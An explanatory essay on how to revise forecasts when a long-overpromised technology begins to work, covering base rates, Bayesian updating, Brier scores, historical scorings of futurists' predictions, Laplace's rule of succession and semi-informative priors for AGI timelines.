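# How to update forecasts when a long-overpromised technology starts to work

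## What does it mean to say that an overpromised technology now works?

A technology forecast predicts when a machine, material or process will appear, how well it will perform, or how quickly people will take it up. This is close to the definition in the U.S. National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010). Some technologies attract such predictions for decades before anyone can use them. Laser weapons are a familiar example. Frank Kendall, a senior Pentagon official, described directed energy as "always five years away" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Five Years is a Very Long Time*. In March 2026, Israel's military acknowledged that it was not regularly using a laser that the Defense Ministry had declared operational six months earlier, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel to expand Iron Beam use* (2026).

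For most of an overpromised technology's history, forecasters who discount the developers' promises are right, and each missed date makes discounting look wiser. If the promise then comes true, the same habit makes people respond late. For example, a company might keep training people for work that a machine is about to take over, or a regulator might have no rules ready.

The blog Astral Codex Ten describes a fictional futurist who answers every excited press release with a flat denial. He has the best forecasting record of anyone, but a rock carved with the words "nothing ever changes" could replace him. People consult a futurist mainly to catch the exceptions, and he misses all of them. The National Research Council committee similarly concluded that a forecast is valuable if decisions based on it turn out better than they would have without it. By that standard, a long run of correct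 denials may be worth very little.

The opposite error is to treat one success as proof of every promise. Developers of an overpromised technology have usually made promises ranging from "it can be done" to "it will transform the industry". A success confirms the smallest of these promises but may be little evidence for the largest.

### Four events that people call "working"

Saying that a technology "works" can refer to any of four events, which headline writers tend to merge. The first is a demonstration, in which the technology succeeds under conditions the developer chose. The second is an official declaration by a ministry, regulator or company that the technology is fit for use. The third is routine use, in which people who need the result and could have chosen something else use the technology repeatedly. The fourth is use on a large enough scale to change whatever the promise was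 about, such as prices, casualties or employment.

In a hypothetical case, a company builds a robot that picks strawberries. In the company's own greenhouse, where staff have pruned the plants to keep the fruit visible, the robot picks 96 of 100 ripe berries. A year later, the agriculture ministry certifies it for sale. Two years after that, 40 of the country's 8,000 strawberry farms (0.5%) are paying for the robot for a second season, although they could have hired people. The price of strawberries has not changed, and growers still cannot find enough pickers in June. The robot already worked at the greenhouse demonstration in the sense that it could pick strawberries, but if the promise was that robots would end the shortage of pickers, it still does not work three years later.

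Official declarations that a technology works are particularly confusing because they sound final. Government agencies often rate maturity on a nine-step scale of technology readiness levels. The US Government Accountability Office's *Technology Readiness Levels* puts laboratory demonstrations at around level 4 and reserves level 9 for technology in a product that has operated successfully in its intended environment. The scale does not measure price, so a technology can reach level 9 and still cost more than buyers will pay.

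The US Defense Acquisition University's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)* defines a military system's initial operational capability as the point at which some of the units due to receive it have it and can use and maintain it. Full operational capability extends this to all the units due to receive it. A system can meet either definition while soldiers seldom choose to use it, because both concern only possession and ability. "All the units" may also be a small number if the plan was small.

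The four events don't always happen in the same order. Users sometimes adopt a tool long before any authority approves it, and many technologies never get beyond the demonstration.

### A threshold belongs to a task and a rival

The usefulness threshold, which lies between demonstration and routine use, is the level of performance, cost and reliability at which a buyer prefers a technology to the alternative for a stated task. No one can judge whether a technology is "good enough" without specifying both the task and the alternative.

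Suppose a robot picks a kilogram of strawberries for $1.30 and bruises some of them, while a human picker does it for $1.00 with less damage. For a farm that sells perfect fruit to supermarkets and has enough pickers, the robot is below the threshold. A remote farm that cannot hire anyone in June would otherwise let the fruit rot, so the same robot is worth having as long as the berries sell for more than the cost of picking and transporting them. A jam maker does not care about bruises and will look only at the price.

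Reliability can matter more than average performance. If a harvesting robot breaks down one day in ten during a three-week harvest, the farmer may have to keep a crew on hire anyway and pay for both. Raising the robot's picking rate from 96% to 98% would not fix that problem.

A technology can therefore cross a threshold without improving. If wages rise until hand-picking costs $1.40 a kilogram, the unchanged robot becomes the cheaper option. The technology can also fall back below the threshold if its rival improves, for example if growers adopt a strawberry variety that people can pick twice as fast. A forecaster who follows only laboratory progress will miss both kinds of change.

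### Base rates and hazard rates

A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred in a set of similar past cases, called the reference class. If 4 of 40 earlier harvesting robots went on to routine use within five years, the base rate is 10%. If the forecaster instead counts all kinds of farm machinery and finds 15 successes in 50, it is 30%. (These numbers are invented too.) Neither class is objectively correct, and a person who wants a particular answer can usually find a class that gives it.

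One defence is to fix the procedure before looking at the results. The National Research Council report describes a method from the forecasting researchers Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong. An administrator defines the new case and recruits experts, preferably at least five. The experts list as many past analogies as they can, rate how similar each one is to the new case, and match each analogy's outcome to a possible outcome of the new case. The administrator then derives the forecast using a rule set in advance, for example by adopting the outcome of the analogy rated most similar. The forecast still depends heavily on the experts' judgement, but nobody can drop inconvenient analogies at the end.

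For an event that might happen in any year, the useful quantity is the hazard rate, which is the chance that it happens in the next period given that it has not happened yet. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a volcano with a constant 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting each year, even after 500 quiet years. Yet the chance of at least one eruption in 500 years is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. An adviser who says "not this year" every year will probably be right every year for centuries without knowing anything about volcanoes. A technology's hazard rate may vary over time because engineers learn and prices change.

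### How evidence changes a forecast

Bayes' rule describes how to revise a probability when evidence arrives, and it is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) uses a racehorse whose odds of winning are 7 to 5, which means a 7 in 12 chance. The rule is then:

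new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

On the day of the greenhouse demonstration, the forecaster starts from the base rate, which gives the strawberry robot a 10% chance of reaching routine use within five years, or odds of 1 to 9. If a robot that will reach routine use in that time has an 80% chance of passing such a test at this stage, and one that won't has a 20% chance, the likelihood ratio is 80 divided by 20, or 4. Multiplying the odds by 4 gives 4 to 9, which is a probability of 4/13, or about 31%. The demonstration roughly triples the forecast, but failure is still more likely than success.

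One piece of evidence can make two claims more likely and still leave their probabilities very far apart. A bigger claim is that robots will pick a tenth of the national harvest by the same date. If the forecaster gave this a 1% chance beforehand, applying the same likelihood ratio raises the odds from 1:99 to 4:99, a probability of just under 4%.

The likelihood ratio depends on how the evidence was produced. If the company would have released an impressive video whether or not the robot was any good, the video should hardly change the forecast. The same goes for expert opinion. Astral Codex Ten describes someone who gives a dramatic change a 0.1% chance, consults several experts who all dismiss it, and becomes even more confident that it won't happen. If the experts were only applying the same rule of thumb, they would have dismissed the change whether or not it was coming, so their agreement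 has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the probability should stay at 0.1%.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A single probability forecast is hard to judge, because a 30% forecast is compatible with either outcome. With many forecasts, one can check calibration, which means that events given a 30% chance should happen about 30% of the time. In an early check of this kind, *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau compared 85 rain forecasts with the weather. It rained about half the time when the stated chance was 80% or more, so those forecasts were overconfident.

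Brier also proposed the score now named after him. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* explains its common form, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A 30% forecast scores 0.49 if the event happens, (0.3 − 1)², and 0.09 if it does not. Brier's original version adds up the squared differences for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1. In both versions, forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe.

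The score helps us see what is wrong with the futurist who denies everything. Suppose four people each forecast the same 100 technology promises, two of which come true.

| Forecaster | Score on all 100 promises | Score on the two that came true |
|---|---|---|
| Says 0% every time | 0.0200 | 1.00 |
| Says 2% every time | 0.0196 | 0.96 |
| Says 40% for five promises, including the two that come true, and 0% for the rest | 0.0120 | 0.36 |
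| Says 50% every time | 0.2500 | 0.25 |

On the full list, the person who always says 0% scores far better than the enthusiast who always says 50%, but the score of 0.02 mostly reflects how rare success was. For this reason NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, advises against comparing Brier scores from different samples and recommends measuring the improvement over a standard forecast, such as the base rate. By that measure, the 0% forecaster does slightly worse than someone who knows only the base rate. The third forecaster, who raised three false alarms, improves on the base rate by about 39%. The table also shows that calibration is not sufficient, because the person who says 2% every time is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell anyone which promise to prepare for.

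The right-hand column can also mislead, because the enthusiast comes out best if people consider only the technologies that succeeded. Statisticians call this problem the "forecaster's dilemma", which is different from the dilemma at the start of this section. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) points out that if the public judges forecasters only after a catastrophe, always predicting catastrophe becomes a worthwhile strategy. In the paper's simulation, a deliberately biased forecast had about ten times the mean squared error of the best possible forecast over all cases (6.96 against 0.67), but a lower error among the largest 5% of outcomes (1.61 against 2.12). So people who said "soon" for forty years do not become good forecasters in the year the technology arrives, because their record also includes the other thirty-nine years.

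### What makes a forecast resolvable

Forecasts can be scored only if people can later agree on what happened. A resolvable forecast therefore needs an event, a date and a way to judge it. The forecasting platform Metaculus, in its *Question writing and submission guidelines*, asks question writers to define their terms, name an authoritative source and say what happens if that source stops publishing. It also recommends a test from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which is whether someone who could see the future would be able to say definitely if the event had occurred. "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails this test, while "Will the US lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's GDP rankings before 2050?" does much better.

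"The technology will work" is also too vague a forecast, and even careful wording can turn out to be ambiguous. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* (Gil, 2021) describes a 2016 bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly of cultured meat for less than $100. When the bet came due, it was unclear what "regularly", "sell" and "restaurant" meant, partly because one company's test kitchen had been giving such food away. The two sides needed an arbiter, who was not certain of the ruling even after making it.

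A precise question can also fail to capture what people want to know. Gil describes a prediction market on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. The launch took place, but the market resolved as "no" because its rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which declined to give it.

Gil suggests asking several well-specified questions about a topic, and the four events are a natural way to divide them. For the strawberry robot, one question might be whether the ministry will certify it by the end of 2028. Another could be whether at least 20 farms will have paid for a second season by the end of 2030, according to the growers' association, and a third whether robots will pick a tenth of the national harvest in 2030, according to the farm census. A sensible forecaster could give these very different probabilities. The questions would still need careful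 wording. If a subsidy covers most of the bill, 20 farms might pay the rest for a second season even though none would choose the robot over a human picker at full price, and the question about routine use would still resolve as "yes".

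## How often have technology forecasts come true?

Success rates in published scorings of technology forecasts range from 3% to 89%. The rates depend partly on the forecasters' skill, but also on how far ahead they were forecasting, which technologies they chose and what the judges counted as a success. Few scorings provide any evidence on how often technologies that have disappointed people for decades eventually become useful.

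### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered "very likely" in the last third of the century. Albright's *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002) found that fewer than half had arrived in time. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were correct, while no other field did better than about 50%. Albright attributes the difference to the steady trends in cost and performance that computing was already following in 1967.

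According to Muehlhauser (2017), a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, eight experts independently rated each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"), where 2 meant a good prediction that had come true and 3 meant "Not Yet". A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% passed. This rule can fail a forecast that nearly every judge thought had come true, since seven ratings of 2 and one of 3 average 2.125. It can also pass a forecast that half the judges thought hadn't happened yet, if four rate it 1 and four rate it 3.

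Broad wording also helped forecasts earn high ratings. One of the four best-rated forecasts was for "multiple applications" of lasers, from measuring and welding to destroying things. Lasers were used for many of those purposes by 2000, but armies were not routinely using them as weapons. The four worst-rated forecasts included human hibernation and inexpensive defence against ballistic missiles.

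Muehlhauser mainly criticizes Kahn and Wiener for being far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates behind the list. For a separate list of 25 "less likely" innovations, they suggested odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1 (17% to 83%), so they must have thought the main 100 were more than 83% likely. If they had given each of those 100 a 90% chance, their Brier score would have been about 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% every time.

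It is harder to say whether 45% is a poor success rate. Muehlhauser points out that we have no poll from the time in which other experts forecast the same 100 innovations, so we don't know how surprising the successes were.

### Forecasts can be too late as well as too early

The evidence is poor for correcting optimism by adding a fixed delay, such as ten years, to whatever date developers announce. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) found that forecasters were as likely to overestimate the time an event would take as to underestimate it. Adding ten years to every forecast would therefore improve some and make others worse.

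Of the nine attributes that Fye and colleagues examined, only the forecasting method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods gave the most accurate forecasts overall. Methods that relied on experts produced the most forecasts of events that eventually happened, which suggests that experts are better at predicting whether something will happen than when.

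*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, by Kott and Perconti (2018) of the US Army Research Laboratory, summarises Fye and colleagues' results by horizon. About 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of longer-range forecasts. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast horizon on either side of the predicted year. For example, a forecast made in 2000 for 2010 would succeed if the event happened between 2007 and 2013. Some of the events in the 86% of longer-range forecasts counted as failures may therefore have happened, but outside the window.

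These forecasts, however, covered technology in general. People who study a technology because its developers keep missing their dates have already picked cases where optimism was wrong. Correcting for delay may make sense there, but the size of the correction should come from the record of that technology or similar ones. The online essay *Futurism's Track Record* gives a different impression from Fye and colleagues, though it provides no count. It describes past futurists as fairly good at judging what would be technically feasible, often too optimistic about timing, and poor at predicting which feasible things would make commercial sense.

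### Why military forecasts scored so well

Kott and Perconti found much higher accuracy in their own study. They collected 81 statements about the military technology of 2020 from five sets of sources, mostly from the 1990s, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists then rated the statements in their fields from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). The average rating was 0.76, and 81% of the statements scored at least 0.5. Kott and Perconti also judged that at least 72 of the 81 statements, or 89%, had pointed to a line of research that had advanced and was still attracting investment.

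Kott and Perconti defined success generously. They counted a forecast as entirely true if, in any technologically developed country, someone had built a system and qualified it through tests, was offering it for sale, or was using it even experimentally. They chose this standard to separate the progress of technology from the effects of wars and markets. But buyers' preferences define a usefulness threshold, so the 76% figure is weak evidence of routine use. The 89% figure is even weaker evidence, since a technology can remain a promising research area for decades without anyone using it.

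As in Albright's study, forecasts about information technology did better. Forecasts about sensing, cyber and electronic warfare, and command and control averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. The lowest-scoring category, at 0.50, was weapons that hit targets in direct view, including lasers. Forecasters disagreed about lasers. One wrote that they would not be available on ground or air platforms, while two others expected airborne lasers that could destroy aircraft.

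Kott and Perconti also removed qualifiers such as "if sufficient progress is made", left out vague statements, and did not count technologies that arrived but that no one on the list had predicted. They consider the last omission a serious limitation, because failing to foresee an enemy's weapon can do as much harm as expecting one that never comes.

Success rates also depend on the kinds of predictions made. Kott and Perconti compare their result with a 1981 exercise on mental health care, in which 13 of 18 predictions (72%) proved correct 30 years later. Half of the predictions were that something would not happen, which can be much safer to predict, so the 72% doesn't show that the people who made them were better forecasters than Kahn and Wiener.

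### The dispute over famous futurists

The judge's leniency matters most when the forecasts are vague. *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (Karnofsky, 2022) describes an effort to score predictions made by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" science fiction writers of the mid-20th century. Karnofsky chose them by searching online for that phrase, to avoid picking people who were famous for being right. The research group Arb Research looked for predictions in about a third of their nonfiction and sorted them into right, wrong, and "ambiguous or near miss". Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb generally assumed they looked as far ahead as the same author's dated predictions did on average.

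The counts below cover predictions for at least 30 years ahead. Karnofsky calculated the first percentage, which excludes ambiguous predictions. The second percentage includes them all as wrong.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Success rate without the ambiguous group | Success rate if that group is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
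| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Smaller categories move further. On purely technological questions, Asimov had 11 right, 4 wrong and 8 ambiguous, which could be 73% or 48%.

Karnofsky considers the overall record "fine", because these were casual guesses, many were not obvious, and a good share came true. Other futurists get much lower numbers under stricter scoring, which counts a near miss as a miss and doesn't count a statement that something "may" happen as a prediction. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has claimed 86% accuracy, but only 4 of the 59 predictions (7%) in a list that one of his business partners cited to support that claim were correct under strict scoring. Similar scoring gives 10% for the business author Patrick Dixon and 3% for part of a book by the physicist Michio Kaku.

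Much of the gap comes from comparing different people, but estimates of Kurzweil's accuracy also conflict. Karnofsky cites a project in which volunteers rated Kurzweil's 1999 predictions about 2019. Of all their ratings, 52% were "false", and "false" or "weakly false" outnumbered "true" or "weakly true" by almost three to one. Averaging the ratings for each of the 105 predictions gives only 3 that round to "true" and 32 that round to "false". But a prediction that half the raters call "true" and half call "false" averages to "cannot decide", which may help to explain why so few round to "true".

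Judges can also be too harsh. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that space travel would come "not fifty years from now, but much sooner". Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth 12 years later, yet a reader of Karnofsky's article noticed that the prediction had been marked incorrect. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model rescore one of Asimov's newspaper articles, and it agreed with Arb's scores on 7 of the 10 predictions that could be matched. Journalists disagreed even more about Asimov's overall vision of 2014, which Vice called "wildly off" and Business Insider called "spot on".

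Lenient scoring may be reasonable for judging whether a writer had a sensible picture of the future, but someone who has to spend money before a certain date needs the strict score. Neither method works if the forecast is too vague. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, concluded that it is difficult to learn much from past long-range forecasts, partly because so many were too imprecise to judge.

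### Who gains from an optimistic forecast

Forecasts from people who are selling a technology should be assessed separately. Funk (2019) argues in *What's Behind Technological Hype?* that investors, consultants, universities and journalists benefit from exaggeration. Consultants find more clients if companies believe their current methods will soon be obsolete. University press offices often imply that a product is close when the researchers know it is many years away. Websites earn money from page views.

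Funk's clearest example is the US National Science Foundation's 2001 forecast that nanotechnology would be worth $1 trillion by 2015. Funk puts the market for graphene and carbon nanotubes, the most hyped nanotechnologies, at far less than $5 billion. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the forecast covered the whole field and Funk's figure covers only two materials.

Funk explains why promoters might be optimistic but doesn't measure how often they are wrong. His article is compatible with the balanced errors that Fye and colleagues found, since they sampled forecasts in general rather than only sales pitches. Funk's examples also show that hype is weak evidence of failure. In 2019 he included AI and electric vehicles among overhyped technologies, and both have since gained very large numbers of users. Promoters exaggerate whether or not a technology succeeds, so their enthusiasm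 should barely change a forecast.

### A base rate for long-promised technologies

A forecaster would want to know how many technologies became useful after decades of promises, and how long they took. The scored collections don't include this information because they record predictions rather than the later history of each technology.

An informal set of timelines from 2020 covers 18 technologies and can serve as a small reference class. Eight were already in wide use, including mobile phones and contact lenses. Six were making progress but were not mainstream, such as virtual reality and self-driving vehicles. Four had barely begun or did not exist, including flying cars and teleportation. The success rate is 44% (8 of 18) if all the technologies count, and 67% (8 of 12) if the six still in progress are left out.

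But many of the 18 are poor matches for the question. The first nuclear weapons came only seven years after the discovery of fission, and nobody has ever built a teleporter. A narrower rule would include a technology only if people had a known early version or serious attempt at least 20 years before it became useful, or at least 20 years before 2020 if it was still waiting. That leaves nine. Virtual reality, text generation, self-driving vehicles and flying cars had not reached wide use by 2020, and these five had:

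| Technology | Early attempt | Rough date of usefulness | Wait in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasting | 1861, daily forecasts in *The Times* | 1955, practical forecasts by computer | 94 |
| Reading printed text by machine | 1931, patent for a reading machine | 1974, software for almost any font | 43 |
| Speech recognition | 1952, machine that recognised spoken digits | 2011, Apple's Siri | 59 |
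| Machine translation | 1954, public demonstration with 49 sentences | 2016, Google Translate adopts neural networks | 62 |
| Contact lenses | 1888, glass lenses | 1949, smaller lenses that people could wear all day | 61 |

On this count, the success rate is 5 in 9, or 56%. If we exclude everything still in progress and count only flying cars as a failure, it rises to 5 in 6, or 83%.

Both the start and end dates in the table are debatable. A Canadian system was translating about 80,000 words of weather forecasts a day from 1977, so the wait for machine translation was 23 years for that one task, rather than 62. The timeline for self-driving vehicles, for example, starts in 1925 with a radio-controlled car steered by a person in another car.

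Undecided cases bias the success rate whether we count them as failures or leave them out. Counting them as failures makes the rate too low, because some will succeed later. Text generation, one of the four cases undecided in 2020, is now in everyday use, which would raise the count from 5 in 9 to 6 in 9. Leaving undecided cases out makes the rate too high, because failures, unlike most successes, rarely have a clear date and so tend to stay undecided. Flying cars, for example, would stay in the undecided group even if they never arrived.

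Counting years of waiting treats the undecided cases more fairly. The rule excludes any technology that became useful within 20 years, so we should leave out the first 20 years of each wait. After that, the nine technologies waited a total of about 440 years up to 2020, and five became useful. That is a hazard rate of about 1.1% a year, or an 11% chance over ten years if the rate is constant. So even though more than half of these technologies eventually became useful, a forecast of "not in the next ten years" would usually have been right.

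The choice of cases may matter more than this arithmetic. Survivorship bias is the error that comes from studying only cases that lasted long enough, or did well enough, for people to notice. Suppose 20 of 100 long-promised technologies become useful, and a historian remembers 18 of those 20 but only 16 of the 80 failures. The historian's list would contain 18 successes in 34 cases, or 53%, although the true rate is 20%. The commenter chris lons raised a similar objection to Karnofsky's sample, suggesting that Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein may have become the Big Three partly because their visions of the future aged well.

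A list can also be biased toward failures. People often stop calling a technology overpromised once it works, so a list of notorious disappointments will contain hardly any successes. Funk's article mentions fusion power, hydrogen vehicles, cellulosic ethanol and magnetically levitated trains as disappointments. Adding those four to the nine cases as failures would cut the success rate from 56% to 38%.

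The success rate also depends on what is counted. In the timelines, nuclear weapons count as a single technology that succeeded, but only 9 of the 34 countries listed as having tried to obtain them did so (26%).

This is a very weak base rate. It rests on nine cases from an unsystematic list, and reasonable choices about which cases to include move it from 38% to 83%. The five successes show that a technology can become useful after disappointing people for decades, but they don't establish whether a forecaster should start from 20% or 80%.

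## What should decades of failed promises do to a forecast?

With such a weak base rate, a forecaster will also want to use the technology's own record. Suppose people have tried for sixty years to build a useful machine and have failed every time. The chance of success in the next few years may be unchanged, much lower, or higher, depending on why they failed.

### If the chance never changes

"Always 25 years away" is an old joke about fusion power, but for some events it would be a correct forecast every year. An atom of the radioactive isotope promethium-145 has a half-life of about 17.7 years, so it has a 50% chance of decaying in that time. The average wait is the half-life divided by 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2), or about 25.5 years. The atom's chance of decaying in the next year is about 3.8%, however old it is. A physicist who has watched one atom for sixty years without seeing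 it decay should still expect to wait another 25.5 years, and give it a 32% chance of decaying in the next ten.

This defence doesn't help promoters who name a date. Even if a technology had the same hazard rate as the atom, its chance of success within 25 years would be only about 62%, so it would be a mistake to promise success by then with confidence.

Physicists also know the atom's hazard rate because they have measured large numbers of identical atoms. Nobody can do that for a technology, so a long failure may mean that the hazard rate was lower than people thought. If the rate were 3.8% a year, the chance of sixty years without success would be only about 10%.

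### If nobody knows the chance

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a way to estimate an unknown hazard rate. It starts with a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely before any evidence arrives. After n failures and no successes, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of success on the next trial at 1/(n + 2).

To look further ahead, the forecaster multiplies the chances of failing on each of the next m trials:

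(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × (n + m)/(n + m + 1)

Almost all the terms cancel, leaving (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), so the chance of at least one success is m/(n + m + 1).

After ten failed years, the chance of success in the next ten is 10/21, or 48%. After thirty it is 24%, and after sixty it is 10/71, or 14%. Each failed decade lowers the forecast by less than the one before. The forecast wait also gets longer instead of staying at 25 years. After sixty failed years, the forecaster should give an even chance that success will take more than another 61 years.

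Sixty years of failure make it very unlikely that a technology was easy, but they are only weak evidence about whether the wait will be a century or a millennium. If the hazard rate (the chance of success in a given year) were 10%, the chance of sixty years of failure would be 0.2%. At a rate of 1%, which implies an average wait of a century, it would be 55%. At 0.1%, which implies a millennium, it would be 94%.

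The uniform prior is a questionable starting point. Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* says the rule assumes that no rate is especially likely beforehand. For a technology, a rate of exactly zero often is, because the technology may be impossible. Suppose the forecaster gives impossibility a 20% chance and spreads the other 80% uniformly. Sixty failed years then raise the chance of impossibility to 94%, and the chance of success in the next ten years is 0.9%, compared with 14% under the uniform prior alone. The difference is so large because the uniform prior makes any possible technology likely to arrive quickly.

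### If failures use up the possibilities

Failure can also make success on the next attempt more likely. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) describes someone looking for a letter by opening the eight drawers of a desk one by one. There is an 80% chance that the letter is in the desk, and each drawer is equally likely to hold it.

| Empty drawers so far | Chance that the letter is in the next drawer | Chance that it is in the desk at all |
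|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 80% |
| 1 | 11% | 78% |
| 4 | 17% | 67% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

One student simplified the calculation by treating the 20% chance that the letter is elsewhere as two more drawers that nobody can open. At the start, there are ten equally likely places. After four drawers turn out to be empty, six places remain, so the chance that the letter is in the next drawer has risen from 1 in 10 to 1 in 6. The chance that it is in the desk at all has fallen from 8 in 10 to 4 in 6, because all the eliminated places were in the desk.

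Suppose, similarly, that engineers know eight ways to build a gripper for the strawberry robot and think there is an 80% chance that exactly one of them works. After four have failed, the fifth is more likely to work than the first was, but the company has less reason to order parts for a factory because the chance that any of the eight works has fallen.

The near-term chance of success rises only if each failure rules out a possibility. Falk and colleagues also consider an absent-minded searcher who forgets which drawers are empty and picks one at random each time. Four failures then lower the chance that the next search succeeds from 10% to about 9%, and the chance that the letter is in the desk to 70%. A research field that keeps repeating the same unsuccessful approach is in a similar position.

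These results are hard to guess. Of the 61 students who answered versions of the desk problem and a similar problem about a late bus, only 12 saw that the chance of success soon rises while the chance of eventual success falls. Many treated the original probability as a fixed property of the desk, and some seemed to misapply the lesson that past coin flips don't affect the next one. When Falk and colleagues replaced "somewhere else" with two locked drawers, 18 of another 54 students solved the desk problem, but none of the 54 then solved the bus problem.

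A rising chance of success in the near term can keep a search going for a very long time. *Never-ending Search for Innovation* (Benkert and Letina, 2024) models a researcher who chooses among several projects, only one of which could succeed. It shows that if the search is worth starting, the best policy is to continue until it succeeds, even though it may never succeed. Sixty years of continued funding is therefore weak evidence that a field is close to success.

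### Promises and serious attempts

In the desk problem, each failure means that someone opened a drawer and didn't find the letter. But much of the history of an overpromised technology consists of announcements, which are like saying the letter is in the fifth drawer without opening it.

Suppose a robot company has a 95% chance of promising a useful robot within five years if the promise is true, and a 90% chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 95/90, or about 1.06, so the promise should move a 10% forecast to about 10.5%. If five years then pass without a useful robot, the forecaster learns something from the five years of unsuccessful work but almost nothing more from the broken promise. If ten companies miss the same date, that counts as fifty years of failure only if they were trying different things.

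Broken promises are good evidence about the people who make them. A forecaster who relied on a promoter's dates should return to the base rate, but the broken promises don't imply that the technology will arrive later than that base rate suggests. Muehlhauser's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* describes a common view that because people repeatedly overhyped AI in the past, current projections are probably too optimistic. That inference is reasonable for projections from the same kind of promoter, but much weaker for projections based on something else.

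A serious attempt has a real chance of succeeding if the idea is sound. Falk and colleagues mention a searcher who may overlook the letter even in the right drawer. If the searcher would notice it only half the time, four apparently empty drawers lower the chance that it is in the desk from 80% to 75%, instead of to 67%. A project that is underfunded or lacks a necessary part is like a careless search. If an early strawberry robot had no camera that could find berries under leaves, its failure is hardly evidence against its gripper.

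### What should count as a trial?

The rule of succession uses the number of failed trials, and the examples so far have treated each year as a trial. But a technology doesn't advance just because a year passes. Supporters of fusion power, for example, often blame its delays on a lack of money.

Changing the unit from years to months makes little difference after a long record of failure. Sixty failed years give a 14.1% chance of success in the next ten, and 720 failed months give 14.3%. The unit matters more early in a project, which is one reason Sevilla and Erdil (2022) propose a correction in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*. After n years without a success, their formula gives a chance of m/(n + m) for the next m years, and the answer is the same in any unit of time.

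Measuring effort in money instead of years can have a much larger effect. If a field spent $60 million over sixty years and will spend another $60 million in the next ten, the corrected formula gives 10/70, or 14%, by years and 60/120, or 50%, by money. The 50% is too high if the extra money pays for ten copies of the same experiment. Counting experiments would avoid that problem, but someone would have to decide which ones were different enough to count.

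### Davidson's semi-informative priors

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) works through these choices for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. AI research began in earnest in 1956, so by the end of 2020, 64 years had passed without AGI. With each year counted as one trial, the rule of succession gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But the same rule would have given a 50% chance of success in the first year of research and a 91% chance in the first ten. With one-month trials, the ten-year figure would have been 99%.

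Davidson's remedy is to choose a more plausible first-trial probability, which is the chance of success on the first trial. The rule of succession behaves as if the forecaster had already seen two trials, one of them successful. A first-trial probability of 1/300 is like having seen 300 trials with one success. In general, if the first-trial probability is 1/N, the chance of success in the next m trials after n failures is:

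m/(n + m + N − 1)

Setting N to 2 gives the rule of succession again. The table applies the formula to a 16-year period, first at the start of research and then after 64 years without success.

| First-trial probability | Chance of success in the first 16 years | Chance in the next 16 years, after 64 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 94% | 20% |
| 1/100 | 14% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.6% | 1.5% |

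People who expected the technology to be hard should barely change their minds when it takes a long time. So a very low forecast after decades of failure must come mostly from what the forecaster believed at the beginning.

Davidson prefers a value of about 1/300, which implies a 25% chance of success within a century. Davidson based this partly on 11 ambitious research efforts that took a median of 75 years. All 11 succeeded, so Davidson lowered the estimate to allow for selection bias, but the size of the adjustment is a matter of judgement.

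Davidson's central forecast for AGI by 2036 was 4% when each calendar year counted as a trial. Counting each 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers as a trial instead doubled the forecast to 8%. The number of AI papers had been growing by about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for the number of researchers across US research and development, so each calendar year counted as about two and a half years of typical growth. The 64 failed years become about 160, the next 16 become about 40, and the forecast becomes 40/(160 + 40 + 299), or 8%.

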